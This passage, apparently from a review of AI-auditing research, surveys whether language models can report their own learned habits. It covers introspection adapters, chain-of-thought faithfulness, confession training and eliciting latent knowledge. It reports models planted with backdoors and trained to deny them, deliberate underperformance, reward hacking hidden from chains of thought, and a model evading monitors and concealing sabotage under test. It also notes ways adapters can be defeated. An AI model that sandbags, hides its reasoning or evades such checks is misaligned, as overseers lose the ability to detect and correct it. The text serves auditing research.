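|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | Themselves | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | Capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | Themselves | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | Capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |

When the models were given only a description, their statements about themselves were almost useless. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to an objection, whatever the subject. Giving the models the exact questions helped, but asking a model about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking it about itself.

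The average of other models' answers about *themselves* was an even better guide to a given model's behaviour, with a correlation of 0.35. This is partly because averaging smooths out individual errors. The self-advantage avoids this problem by comparing each model's own answers with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, an advantage of only 0.02.

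A model can't show self-knowledge if all models behave alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. In the real data, the share was only about 4% for which exam subjects are hard for a model and 10% for reward hacking, but around 97% for breaking a company's policies while serving its customers. The lack of self-advantage means little for exam subjects. It is harder to dismiss for policy violations, although the models saw only the opening of each customer conversation and may have failed because long conversations are hard to predict.

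When the models saw the exact questions, their predictions of their own behaviour added a little to what could be inferred from other models' measured behaviour, mainly for discrimination and sycophancy. This could reflect self-knowledge, but a model could also get the same result just by reading the questions well.

Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had correlations only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models. The margin of error runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Where the large models predicted their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models better.

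The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' estimates for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. When the models could see the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. An auditor who wants a forecast would therefore do better to ask what a capable AI agent would do, which gives equally accurate predictions with less of this bias.

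Correlations can miss differences in how often models misbehave, which matter for detecting misalignment. If one model cheats on 20% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and another on 40% and 80%, their rates are perfectly correlated, although the second model cheats twice as often. The main results therefore show whether models know *when* they are likely to misbehave, but are weaker evidence of whether an unusually bad model knows that it is unusual. The flattering bias also gives some reason to doubt that it does. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully determine whether models were unaware of their behaviour or deliberately misreported it.

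### Following a rule without being able to list it

A model may follow a rule and still fail to name it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from sample recipes in which a program had replaced the five ingredients, for example butter with olive oil. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each banned ingredient it left out. The training prompts never mentioned the rule. Agarwal then questioned the models on 100 new dishes in four ways.

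| Measurement | Before training | Trained on samples | Trained by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes for which the model's own list of ingredients avoided all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Dishes for which it named a banned ingredient as one a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients it listed as ones it would avoid, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Answers naming a banned ingredient after a prompt saying that it had been trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |

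The trained models followed the rule about nine times in ten but could hardly list the ingredients it covered. This may be because training made the models less likely to write the words "butter" or "garlic" at all, even when describing what a chef would do (second row), and a model that avoids a word can't easily name it as something it avoids. RL had the stronger effect, probably because its reward depended only on the absence of five ingredients, while the sample recipes also taught the model to imitate everything else in them.

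Before training, the model used banned ingredients in 96% of dishes, so it had no rule of avoiding them to report, although Agarwal describes the change as a loss of reporting ability. In 65% of its answers to the last question, it still named at least one banned ingredient as something it avoided. Those answers were false, and they earned points only because butter and sugar are common things to avoid. The prompt had told the model that it was trained to avoid some ingredients, and the model supplied plausible ones, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects supplied plausible reasons.

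The trained model did much better when Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use. Its answers correctly predicted whether each banned ingredient would appear in its recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often the model avoided each ingredient. Agarwal concludes that the model had lost only the ability to list the rule on request, not access to the rule in general. That is reasonable, but answering the question means writing a list of ingredients, which is nearly the same task as writing the recipe. The comparison also involved no second model, so it does not measure self-advantage, and an outside observer who had seen a few of the recipes might have predicted the rest equally well.

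The study covers one small model and five harmless ingredients, but it suggests that training a model never to mention a subject may leave it unable to report how it handles that subject. Auditors could mistake this inability for learned deception.

A model can also describe a method that it doesn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one arithmetic case, the model's explanation of how it had reached its answer differed from the computation they traced. This is not surprising, because training on sums rewards any calculation that gives the right total, while training on text teaches a model how people explain sums. Nothing ensures that the explanation matches the calculation. An auditor who checked only whether the answer was correct and the explanation clear could therefore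 miss the difference.

### Task-specific self-reports

Kutsyk and Zieliński tried to make better use of whatever information a model has. They give each fine-tuned model its own adapter to help it describe what it learned:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on its training prompts and on ordinary prompts, and record the activations just before each answer begins.
2. Subtract the average for the ordinary prompts from the average for the training prompts. The difference represents the learned behaviour.
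3. Train the adapter on general statements about the model, such as the opening of a sentence about what users might find unusual in its replies. The training favours activations that resemble the difference from step 2.
4. Add a penalty that stops the model from performing the behaviour when it should describe it, for example by replying in French instead of reporting that it switches to French.

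The researchers tested eight versions of the model Qwen3-14B. Seven had a planted behaviour, such as switching to French after a rare marker or adding poison to fish recipes, and the eighth had none. They asked each version 100 general questions, five times each, and none of the questions named the behaviour. Another language model compared every answer with a one-sentence description of the correct behaviour, and a question counted as a hit if at least one of its five answers matched.

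The new method scored hits on an average of 66% of the questions, compared with 39% for introspection adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter on many models and applies it to new ones. The new method found something in every version, while the earlier one scored below 10% on three of them. False claims about unusual behaviour made up 29% of all answers from the new method and 59% from the earlier one. When human raters checked the judging model's labels, the new method still produced fewer false claims, though by a smaller margin.

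In a second experiment with four versions of the model Gemma-4-12B, two versions never reported their behaviour without an adapter. With an adapter, one of them reported it for 40% of the questions and the other for 67%.

These figures measure the quality of the reports. No auditor used the reports in a live investigation, and the figures overstate what an auditor would learn from a single answer. If one answer in five is correct and the answers are independent, 67% of questions will have at least one correct answer among five (1 − 0.8⁵), but the auditor would still have to work out which answers were correct.

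Even reports that described the behaviour correctly often included a made-up trigger for it, such as a greeting in Spanish. A report from the sales agent might be right that the agent rushes some customers into signing, but wrong that the time of day triggers this. The auditor would know what behaviour to look for, but might test the wrong customers.

The method also needs the training data, which an auditor could read instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore checked whether the model's reports went beyond what the data showed. One version was trained only on wrong answers to trivia questions but became untruthful more broadly. The judging model classed 420 of this version's 500 answers as correct descriptions of the general tendency, but human raters agreed with only about 30% of such classifications across the experiment. A good way to test whether a model has access to its own learned behaviour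 would be to give a second model the same data and ask it to guess what the first had learned.

There is better evidence that the reports depend on the model itself. The researchers saved five copies of one version while it was learning to switch to French, and trained an adapter for each. For the copies that had barely learned the habit, at most 8% of the questions were hits, compared with more than half once the habit was well established. The training data were the same throughout, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

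### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they ask different kinds of questions. A model predicting a single short answer can carry out some of the same calculation that would produce the answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can't predict a rate across many situations this way, because no single calculation contains the rate. This fits the success of Binder's short predictions and the failure of most predictions in *Strangers to Themselves*, but it doesn't explain why *Would this change your answer?* found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour on single prompts.

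Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. The same shift is probably present when the model answers a question about itself, and can influence the answer. That would explain why models can describe a habit after narrow training, why a single fixed vector can produce this ability, and why the ability weakens when the habit depends on a trigger that the auditor's question doesn't contain. Broad training leaves few such traces, so the best evidence that models have access to their learned habits may come from narrowly fine-tuned models, which least resemble commercial ones.

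Training can also make a model's reports match its behaviour more or less closely. Binder's models got better at predicting their own behaviour when trained to do so, while Agarwal's lost the ability to use the words they needed to describe their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried Binder's approach on four models and found that it helped only with the kinds of question used in training. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model's reports could partly describe how it used to behave.

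These differences explain much of the conflict, but probably not all of it. No study has varied the question, the behaviour and the training separately on the same models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and *Would this change your answer?* both concern how a model responds to particular prompts, but their results conflict. This may be because one used free explanations and the other used yes-or-no claims.

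Self-reports based on general knowledge of AI assistants can be accurate for most models and still not help an auditor find a dangerous one. If 1 model in 100 has a dangerous habit and all 100 describe a typical, harmless assistant, 99 descriptions will be accurate, and the only inaccurate one will come from the model the auditor is trying to find.

A denial is therefore very weak evidence, since either general knowledge or the flattering bias would produce one anyway. An unprompted admission of something unusual deserves more attention, because neither would readily explain it. The admission still needs checking, as the false claims in Kutsyk and Zieliński's study show, but it gives the auditor a specific behaviour to test for.

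## Training models to report what they have learned

A model may contain information about a habit it can't describe, and training can sometimes help the model report that information. Blandfort and Pawar trained single models to predict their own behavior, with little success on kinds of questions not used in training. In a more ambitious approach, researchers plant a different known habit in each of many copies of a model, then train one small add-on that makes any copy describe its own habit. If the add-on also works on models it wasn't trained on, an auditor can attach it to a model whose habits are unknown.

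### Diff Interpretation Tuning

An early version of this approach is Diff Interpretation Tuning, which Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, named after the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of the original. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one model, each on a different topic.
2. For each copy, write down the correct answer to the question "What topic were you trained on?"
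3. Attach the same adapter to each copy in turn, ask the question, and adjust the adapter to make the correct answer more probable.
4. Attach the finished adapter to new copies and ask them the same question.

In symbols, training looks for the adapter A with the lowest average value of

−log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

where Mᵢ is a copy, q is the question and yᵢ is the correct answer for that copy. The copies' own weights stay fixed.

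In the first test, each copy brought up its topic only if the user's message began with a secret code. One copy, for example, compared language models to basketball stars when given its code and otherwise answered normally. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For copies of the small model Qwen3-4B, the average grade was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. When a separate model guessed the topic from a copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions, it averaged 1.38. The adapter thus revealed, without the code, behaviour that chatting almost never brings out.

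A second test showed that this ability was narrow. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned other copies on made-up news stories and trained an adapter to report the headline behind the stories. On a scale where 1 is the lowest grade, it averaged 4.22 on new copies of the same kind. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news copies, and the news adapter scored only 1.22 on the topic copies.

The researchers also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. These adapters failed on all 100 test copies for each of the five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour it sets off. They compare it to a program that checks a scrambled password. Someone reading the program can see what happens after the right password is entered but can't easily work out the password.

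### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a larger model and a much wider range of habits. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and the procedure had five steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of the model, each with a known behaviour.
2. Pair each copy with a description in the first person, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm".
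3. Train one adapter across all the copies to give the right description in answer to general questions, for example about unusual characteristics.
4. Collect the adapter's answers for some copies held back from step 3, have another model grade their accuracy, and train the adapter to prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones.
5. Attach the adapter to an unfamiliar model that started from the same original, and ask it similar questions.

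Shenoy and colleagues built 682 copies in eight categories and trained most of their main adapters on six or seven of those categories. Some copies had a harmless quirk, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context. Others gave wrong answers unless the user supplied a password, always chose the cheapest home, or hid one harmful habit among several harmless ones. The researchers then tested the adapters on four groups of models that other teams had designed or that were trained using other teams' methods.

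| Unfamiliar models | What came to light with an adapter | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| The 56 *AuditBench* models, trained to deny their planted behaviour | The behaviour, in 59% of investigations | The behaviour, in the other 41% |
| Nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher | The willingness to comply, in 57.8% of attempts | The cipher |
| A model trained to exploit the flaws of reward models, with 52 known habits | 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without an adapter | The aim of scoring highly |
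| Two models that deliberately underperform | Claims of some kind of underperformance, in 33% of answers | The circumstances in which they underperform |

On *AuditBench*, investigations succeeded 53% of the time with the next-best tool and 44% of the time with the best tool that reads a model's internals. However, an investigation counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right, so an auditor would get a list of ten suspicions with a 59% chance that it included the true one.

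The cipher tests allowed five guesses, and Shenoy and colleagues print one list that counted as a success. The first guess, that the model plays down medical emergencies, is a false report that the adapter often produces. The second, that the model follows instructions without ethical objections, is correct. The fourth is that the model refuses harmful requests inconsistently. An auditor would still have to test each guess.

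Such scores also depend on how strictly the grader compares a guess with the truth. According to the documentation for a related tool, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, loosely worded descriptions of the correct behaviour inflate *AuditBench* scores by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5.

### What the false reports look like

When Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to a model without any planted behaviour, the model tended to report behaviours from the adapter's training set. They describe the rate of false reports as high but give no overall figure.

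The adapter reported underperformance in 33% of answers for the two underperforming models, but also in 15.8% of answers for *AuditBench* models that had been given other faults. If 1 model in 100 deliberately underperforms and these rates hold for all models, a single report of underperformance would raise the chance that a model does so from 1% to only about 2%.

An auditor could do better by asking 100 questions and counting the claims if sound models reliably produce fewer claims than underperforming ones, but nobody knows whether they do. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B for comparison, and they warn that the adapter may be responding to some unrelated similarity between the two models and its training examples.

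The choice of training examples also affects what an adapter reports. Adding copies that play harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, reduced correct reports on a group of misaligned *AuditBench* models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful. An auditor who sees only the final answer can't tell how much this kind of bias affected it.

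### Getting more from the same models

More varied training examples help, but only up to a point. Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of categories of training examples from one to seven in experiments on the smaller model Qwen3-14B. The rate of correct reports rose from 20.5% to 64.4% for new behaviours from familiar kinds of training. On *AuditBench*, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10% with five, then levelled off.

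Varied training data also takes a lot of compute to produce, because each example is a whole fine-tuned model. A commenter in the online discussion of *Activation Oracles* makes the same point about Diff Interpretation Tuning. The method in *Activation Oracles* learns from ordinary text instead.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, get additional examples by averaging the weights of models they already have:

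new model = λ × model A + (1 − λ) × model B

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If model A brings up tidal pools and model B adds spelling mistakes, the new model will tend to do some of both, because models fine-tuned from the same original can usually be averaged without breaking them. A language model combines the two descriptions into one.

The extra examples mainly prevent memorization. Without them, an adapter trained on 520 copies of Qwen3-14B had processed each copy about 18 times after 300 training steps, and it had largely memorized them and stopped improving on *AuditBench*. With WaXup, it kept improving, and the share of correct answers rose by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. These figures are much lower than the 59% above partly because they count single answers from a smaller model, not the best of ten guesses by an investigator.

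Adding random noise to the weights did not help in a separate set of language tasks, so the benefit seems to come from blending real habits. In those tasks, WaXup also made adapters more reliable on test models fine-tuned with different settings. However, only the models were new, since the tasks had appeared in training.

*AuditBench* combines two ways to plant a behaviour with two ways to train a model to deny it. WaXup raised the share of correct answers by 7.3 points in one of the four combinations but by only 0.36 points in the hardest, where the ordinary adapter barely improved on having no adapter. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that the models in the hardest combination are too unlike the training examples for averaging to help much. Averaging can recombine behaviours the original models had, but it can't produce a new kind of behaviour.

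### Testimony or measurement

An auditor who relies on a model's ordinary self-report has to ask whether the model knows the truth (access) and is telling it (honesty). A thermometer can be trusted if it gave correct readings when checked against known temperatures and if current conditions are similar enough for that check to apply. An introspection adapter's output reads like self-report, but it comes from a process much like calibrating an instrument, so it can be assessed in a similar way.

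Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out an ability the model already has. On Qwen3-14B, one of the simplest possible adapters, attached to a single layer, achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. They also examined a copy of the model that had learned to add safety warnings about protective gear to every sentence. Even without the adapter, they found words related to this habit in the middle layers while the copy answered a question about itself, but the words faded before they could affect the answer. With the adapter, the words lasted long enough to appear in the answer.

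Adapters also let models report some habits they had before adapter training. Although nobody had labelled these habits for the adapter, the model described one in 8% of its answers and another in 10%. Without an adapter, it described neither. When researchers added the same habits after adapter training, the rates were 22% and 26%.

These results show that the model contains the information, which is evidence for access, but they don't show that the model produces its reports by monitoring itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes how a model could report accurately on itself without such monitoring. Suppose that tampering with a model makes some of its activations unusually large, and that large activations directly make the sentence "my activations were altered" more likely. The report would be reliable without any self-monitoring, just as the metal strip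 in a thermometer reliably bends as it warms. The paper also notes that fine-tuning a model to report on itself may install a mechanism for that one task instead of revealing a general ability.

In one set of experiments, four models had to say whether researchers had directly altered their activations. The models often answered yes when the researchers had only given them an unusual prompt, even after the researchers had explained the difference. The models were apparently responding to anything unusual, which can make their reports misleading.

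A further reason to see trained reports as measurements is that a separate model can produce them. *LoRAcles* trains language models that take the weights of another model's adapter as input and answer questions about what it learned, so the audited model generates no text. Training examples are easy to produce because each comes from fine-tuning on a few ordinary documents, which also supply the answers. The method used up to 100,000 examples. In its abstract, *LoRAcles* claims the best results so far on *AuditBench* and some success at naming triggers, though only triggers defined by meaning.

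The reports therefore seem better described as measurement than as introspection. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in the strict sense of an advantage over outside observers. The comparison with a thermometer is imperfect, though, because the audited model does most of the computation that produces the report. The model is therefore part of the instrument, and changing it can change how the instrument works.

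### How far to trust a reading

The model's honesty matters less if the auditor treats the adapter's output as a measurement. The *AuditBench* models had learned to deny their behaviour in conversation, yet the adapter often revealed it. To rely on the adapter, the auditor needs to know how often it is wrong on models with known habits, including sound models, and how closely the model being audited resembles them.

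Swapping the weights is a useful check on whether a reader uses the weights it is given. The documentation for *LoRAcle*, a weight reader for a coding model, compares its errors when it receives the correct weights, random noise or the weights of a different fine-tuned model. Errors were by far the lowest with the correct weights and were higher with the wrong model's weights than with noise, so the reader evidently based its answers on the weights. An auditor could run a similar check on an introspection adapter by attaching it to several models and seeing whether its reports change to match each one.

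The first-person wording can make a report sound more convincing than it should. In preliminary experiments in *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, the adapter misreported nearly every time it was given the opening words of its answer, whether those words were misleading or neutral. An auditor should therefore let the model write the whole answer, and should treat a report such as "I downplay fire risks" as a hypothesis to test. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* sensibly proposes that a model's description of itself should agree with its behaviour and internal workings.

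### Defeating the adapter

Someone who wants to hide a behaviour from an introspection adapter can probably do so. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (2026) reports an easy way to defeat auditing tools that are adapters. The adapter's success on *AuditBench* is little reassurance, because the models in that benchmark had learned to withstand questioning, not to defeat this tool.

Keeping adapters secret may help a little. Shenoy and colleagues published theirs, so anyone who fine-tunes the same original model can test the result against them. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that an organization certifying other people's models could keep its adapter private. That would make it harder to evade the adapter by trial and error, but it would not fix a weakness shared by all such adapters.

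Developers could also defeat their own adapter by accident, which is probably a greater danger than sabotage for a company auditing its own model. If the hypothetical heat-pump company lowers its sales agent's reward whenever the adapter reports pressure on customers, the agent may learn to pressure customers without the adapter reporting it, instead of learning to stop. The company should therefore not use the adapter's reports in training, just as it should not give an auditor's objections to a prompt optimizer.

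### A strategy that nobody planted

The strategies auditors most want to find are the hardest test for these adapters. Suppose the heat-pump company trains its agent's weights with RL for several months, rewarding the value of signed contracts. The agent learns to reply faster, lay out quotes more clearly and sound more cheerful. It also learns to press customers slightly harder if they have nobody to check the quote. The auditor's adapter, however, was trained on several hundred copies, most of which had one main habit that somebody had written down in advance.

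The existing results suggest several ways this could go wrong. The adapter might report only the cheerful tone, since *LoRAcles* warns that even its larger-scale method reveals only the most salient changes. It might mention several sales habits but not what they have in common, as happened with the model that exploited reward models. It might also detect the pressure but give the wrong details, as it did for the two underperforming models, where it often described the right kind of behaviour but took the subject and the password from its own training examples.

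Singh and colleagues describe more encouraging evidence from a study by Plunkett and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o random preferences by training it on choices between products such as condos and refrigerators. The model then reported how heavily it weighed each of five attributes. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation between its reports and its actual choices from 0.54 to 0.74 on products left out of that training. The same training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. But the researchers asked only about attributes they had already listed. An auditor would have to suspect that having an adviser matters before asking the sales agent how much weight it gives to whether a customer has one.

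Anthropic used a different trained tool, natural language autoencoders, to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread. The autoencoders revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, they translate activations from particular conversations, so this result does not show whether an adapter could summarize a habit learned over months of training.

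The adapter still needs to be tested on models that developed a strategy through long RL training without anyone planting it. Boëlle and colleagues list the step from ordinary fine-tuning to RL as an open problem. Researchers could start with environments like those of Biddulph and Carroll, where the flaw in the reward is known. They would train some copies of a model by RL with the flawed reward and others with a repaired one, then attach the same adapter to all of them. They could then measure how often the adapter finds exploits that the models trained on the flawed reward discovered for themselves, and how often it reports nonexistent exploits in the models trained on the repaired reward.

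## Whether a model reports its strategy honestly

A model that has information about its strategy may leave it out of an ordinary answer or say something false. An auditor who treats an introspection adapter as a measuring instrument doesn't need the model to be honest.

A model that falsely denies using a strategy may lack access to that information rather than be lying. The clearest experiments therefore supply the information, for example by putting a hint or a secret goal in the prompt, and then look at what the model reports.

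### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why rewarding a model for true answers may not make it honest. In the paper's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecasts, and the system carries out the actions whose forecast looks best to them.

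Some of those forecasts may look good only because someone will tamper with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They want to train another part of the system, the reporter, to use it when answering questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

A developer could train the reporter on simple situations where people know the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But two different reporters would do well in this training. One, the direct translator, takes the answer from the predictor's information and puts it into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

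| Situation | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the camera picture | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the third situation, but adding it to the training data favours the human simulator, because the fake picture also fools the person who supplies the answers. For example, if people label 1,000 situations and are fooled by fake pictures in 10, the direct translator matches 990 of the labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000. If people make no mistakes, both reporters match every label, and Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which one training would find.

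The heat-pump company would have the same problem if it rewarded its sales agent for truthful self-reports. A grader who reads a few polite conversations may conclude that the agent treats all customers alike. The grader would then penalize the agent for admitting that it pressures customers who have no adviser, because the admission looks false, and reward it for repeating what the grader already believes.

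One proposal for favouring the direct translator, discussed in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. This could help because two situations can produce the same video even though the diamond is there in only one of them, and a simple human simulator would give the same answer for both. However, a simulator could use the predictor's internal numbers to choose randomly among the stories that a person would find compatible with the video. Its answers would then vary without being any more honest.

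This theoretical argument about the worst case shows that a good training score doesn't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that models trained this way are usually dishonest. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating the predictor's information is the most natural way to answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models report what influenced them.

### Chains of thought as reports

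A chain of thought is a kind of report that a model makes while it acts. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such reports by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their results and repeats the experiment on more models. Young's version works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it.
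3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity does not explain the omissions. RL that rewarded correct results raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. When RL taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Biddulph and Carroll's RL models also mentioned their exploits less consistently than optimized prompts did.

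Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The rates at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its figure in an earlier study. Young suggests that its score rose because the new hints were more explicit and the criterion for acknowledging them was broader, and that the model may also have changed between the studies.

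The rates also depend heavily on the judging method. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words and used three other models only if it found none.

| Hint towards the wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to the main judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose it before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
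| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Most chains of thought evidently mentioned the professor, but in many of them the stated argument didn't rely on the professor's opinion. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its work even if the hint had no influence. It also argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Step 3 can also introduce error, because a model that changes its answer by chance will sometimes switch to the hinted one and then seem to be concealing the hint's influence when there was none.

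Models acknowledged openly improper hints more often than they acknowledged social pressure, by the main judge's count. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. These results are mildly encouraging for auditors looking for blatant cheating. The Anthropic result for exploits learned through RL is a reason not to rely on them, because those exploits are the closest to real reward hacking.

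Models also mentioned hints far more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers. A rough keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompts only asked the models to choose an answer, not to explain what had influenced them, and omitting a hint from a short answer is different from denying it. Still, an auditor who sees only the answers misses information that the model wrote in its chain of thought.

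### Reasoning that a model can control

OpenAI monitors its models for misbehaviour by using their chains of thought. A model's monitorability is how well this works for that model. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues report that this approach has been effective, but warn that changes in training or still larger models could undermine it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its own chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes hide sabotage from the company's internal monitors.

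Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes OpenAI's tests of whether models can change how they write their reasoning when told to. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. OpenAI wants these rates to be low because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request may also be able to leave out whatever a monitor looks for.

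Astra also needs less written reasoning than earlier models. The publication Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra could solve, without writing any reasoning, mathematical problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. In such cases a monitor has no reasoning to read, even if the model is not hiding anything.

Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests that told Astra to evade the monitors, so it shows what Astra can do more than what Astra tends to do. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes less incriminating reasoning would receive fewer of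 them even if it behaved no better.

According to AI Productivity's account of OpenAI's monitoring, penalizing models for bad reasoning doesn't necessarily stop them from misbehaving, and they may just stop writing down the reasoning that reveals it. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. One candidate is natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text.

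### Confessions with their own reward

A model has an incentive to hide reward hacking if admitting it lowers the model's reward. In December 2025, OpenAI proposed removing that incentive by training models to write confessions. A confession is a separate report on whether the model did what it was supposed to do, and the reward for it depends only on honesty.

The reward for the answer and the reward for the confession have to be separate. Suppose a coding agent cheats on a faulty test and earns 1 point for its answer. If the developer withdrew that point after an honest confession, the agent would do better to deny the cheating. With separate rewards, the agent keeps the point for its answer whatever it confesses, and earns another point if the confession is honest, so it gains by admitting what it did. The confession reveals the cheating, but training still rewards it, so developers also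 have to fix the test.

Someone must still judge whether a confession is honest, so training could again produce a human simulator, here a model that confesses only what the judge is likely to notice. It may still be easier to train a model to confess honestly than to do the task well, because the model can often point the judge to evidence, such as the line of code that cheats.

An auditor will mainly want to know what share of failures goes unconfessed:

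unconfessed share = (failures the model does not confess) / (all failures)

The share of failures that a model doesn't confess should be calculated over all its failures, including those the testers never noticed, but any published rate leaves those out. For example, if testers find 200 failures and the model confesses to 190 of them, the unconfessed share appears to be 5%. If the model also committed 50 failures that the testers missed and it didn't confess, the true share is 60 out of 250, or 24%. A low rate is most convincing for failures that the testers planted or can check by machine.

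### Learning to admit factual mistakes

A model might also learn honesty on easy questions and carry it over to harder ones. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried this with GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained the model on both the answers and the honest replies, so it learned to make mistakes and then admit them.

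The researchers then gave the model four long tasks in which its system prompt contained a secret goal and an order to conceal it. In one, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors, and its secret goal was to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. In another, it worked as a tutor, and its secret goal was to get the user's email address. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden goal.

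This design is unusually good at testing honesty separately from self-knowledge. The model's goal was in the prompt, so a lack of self-knowledge could not explain a denial.

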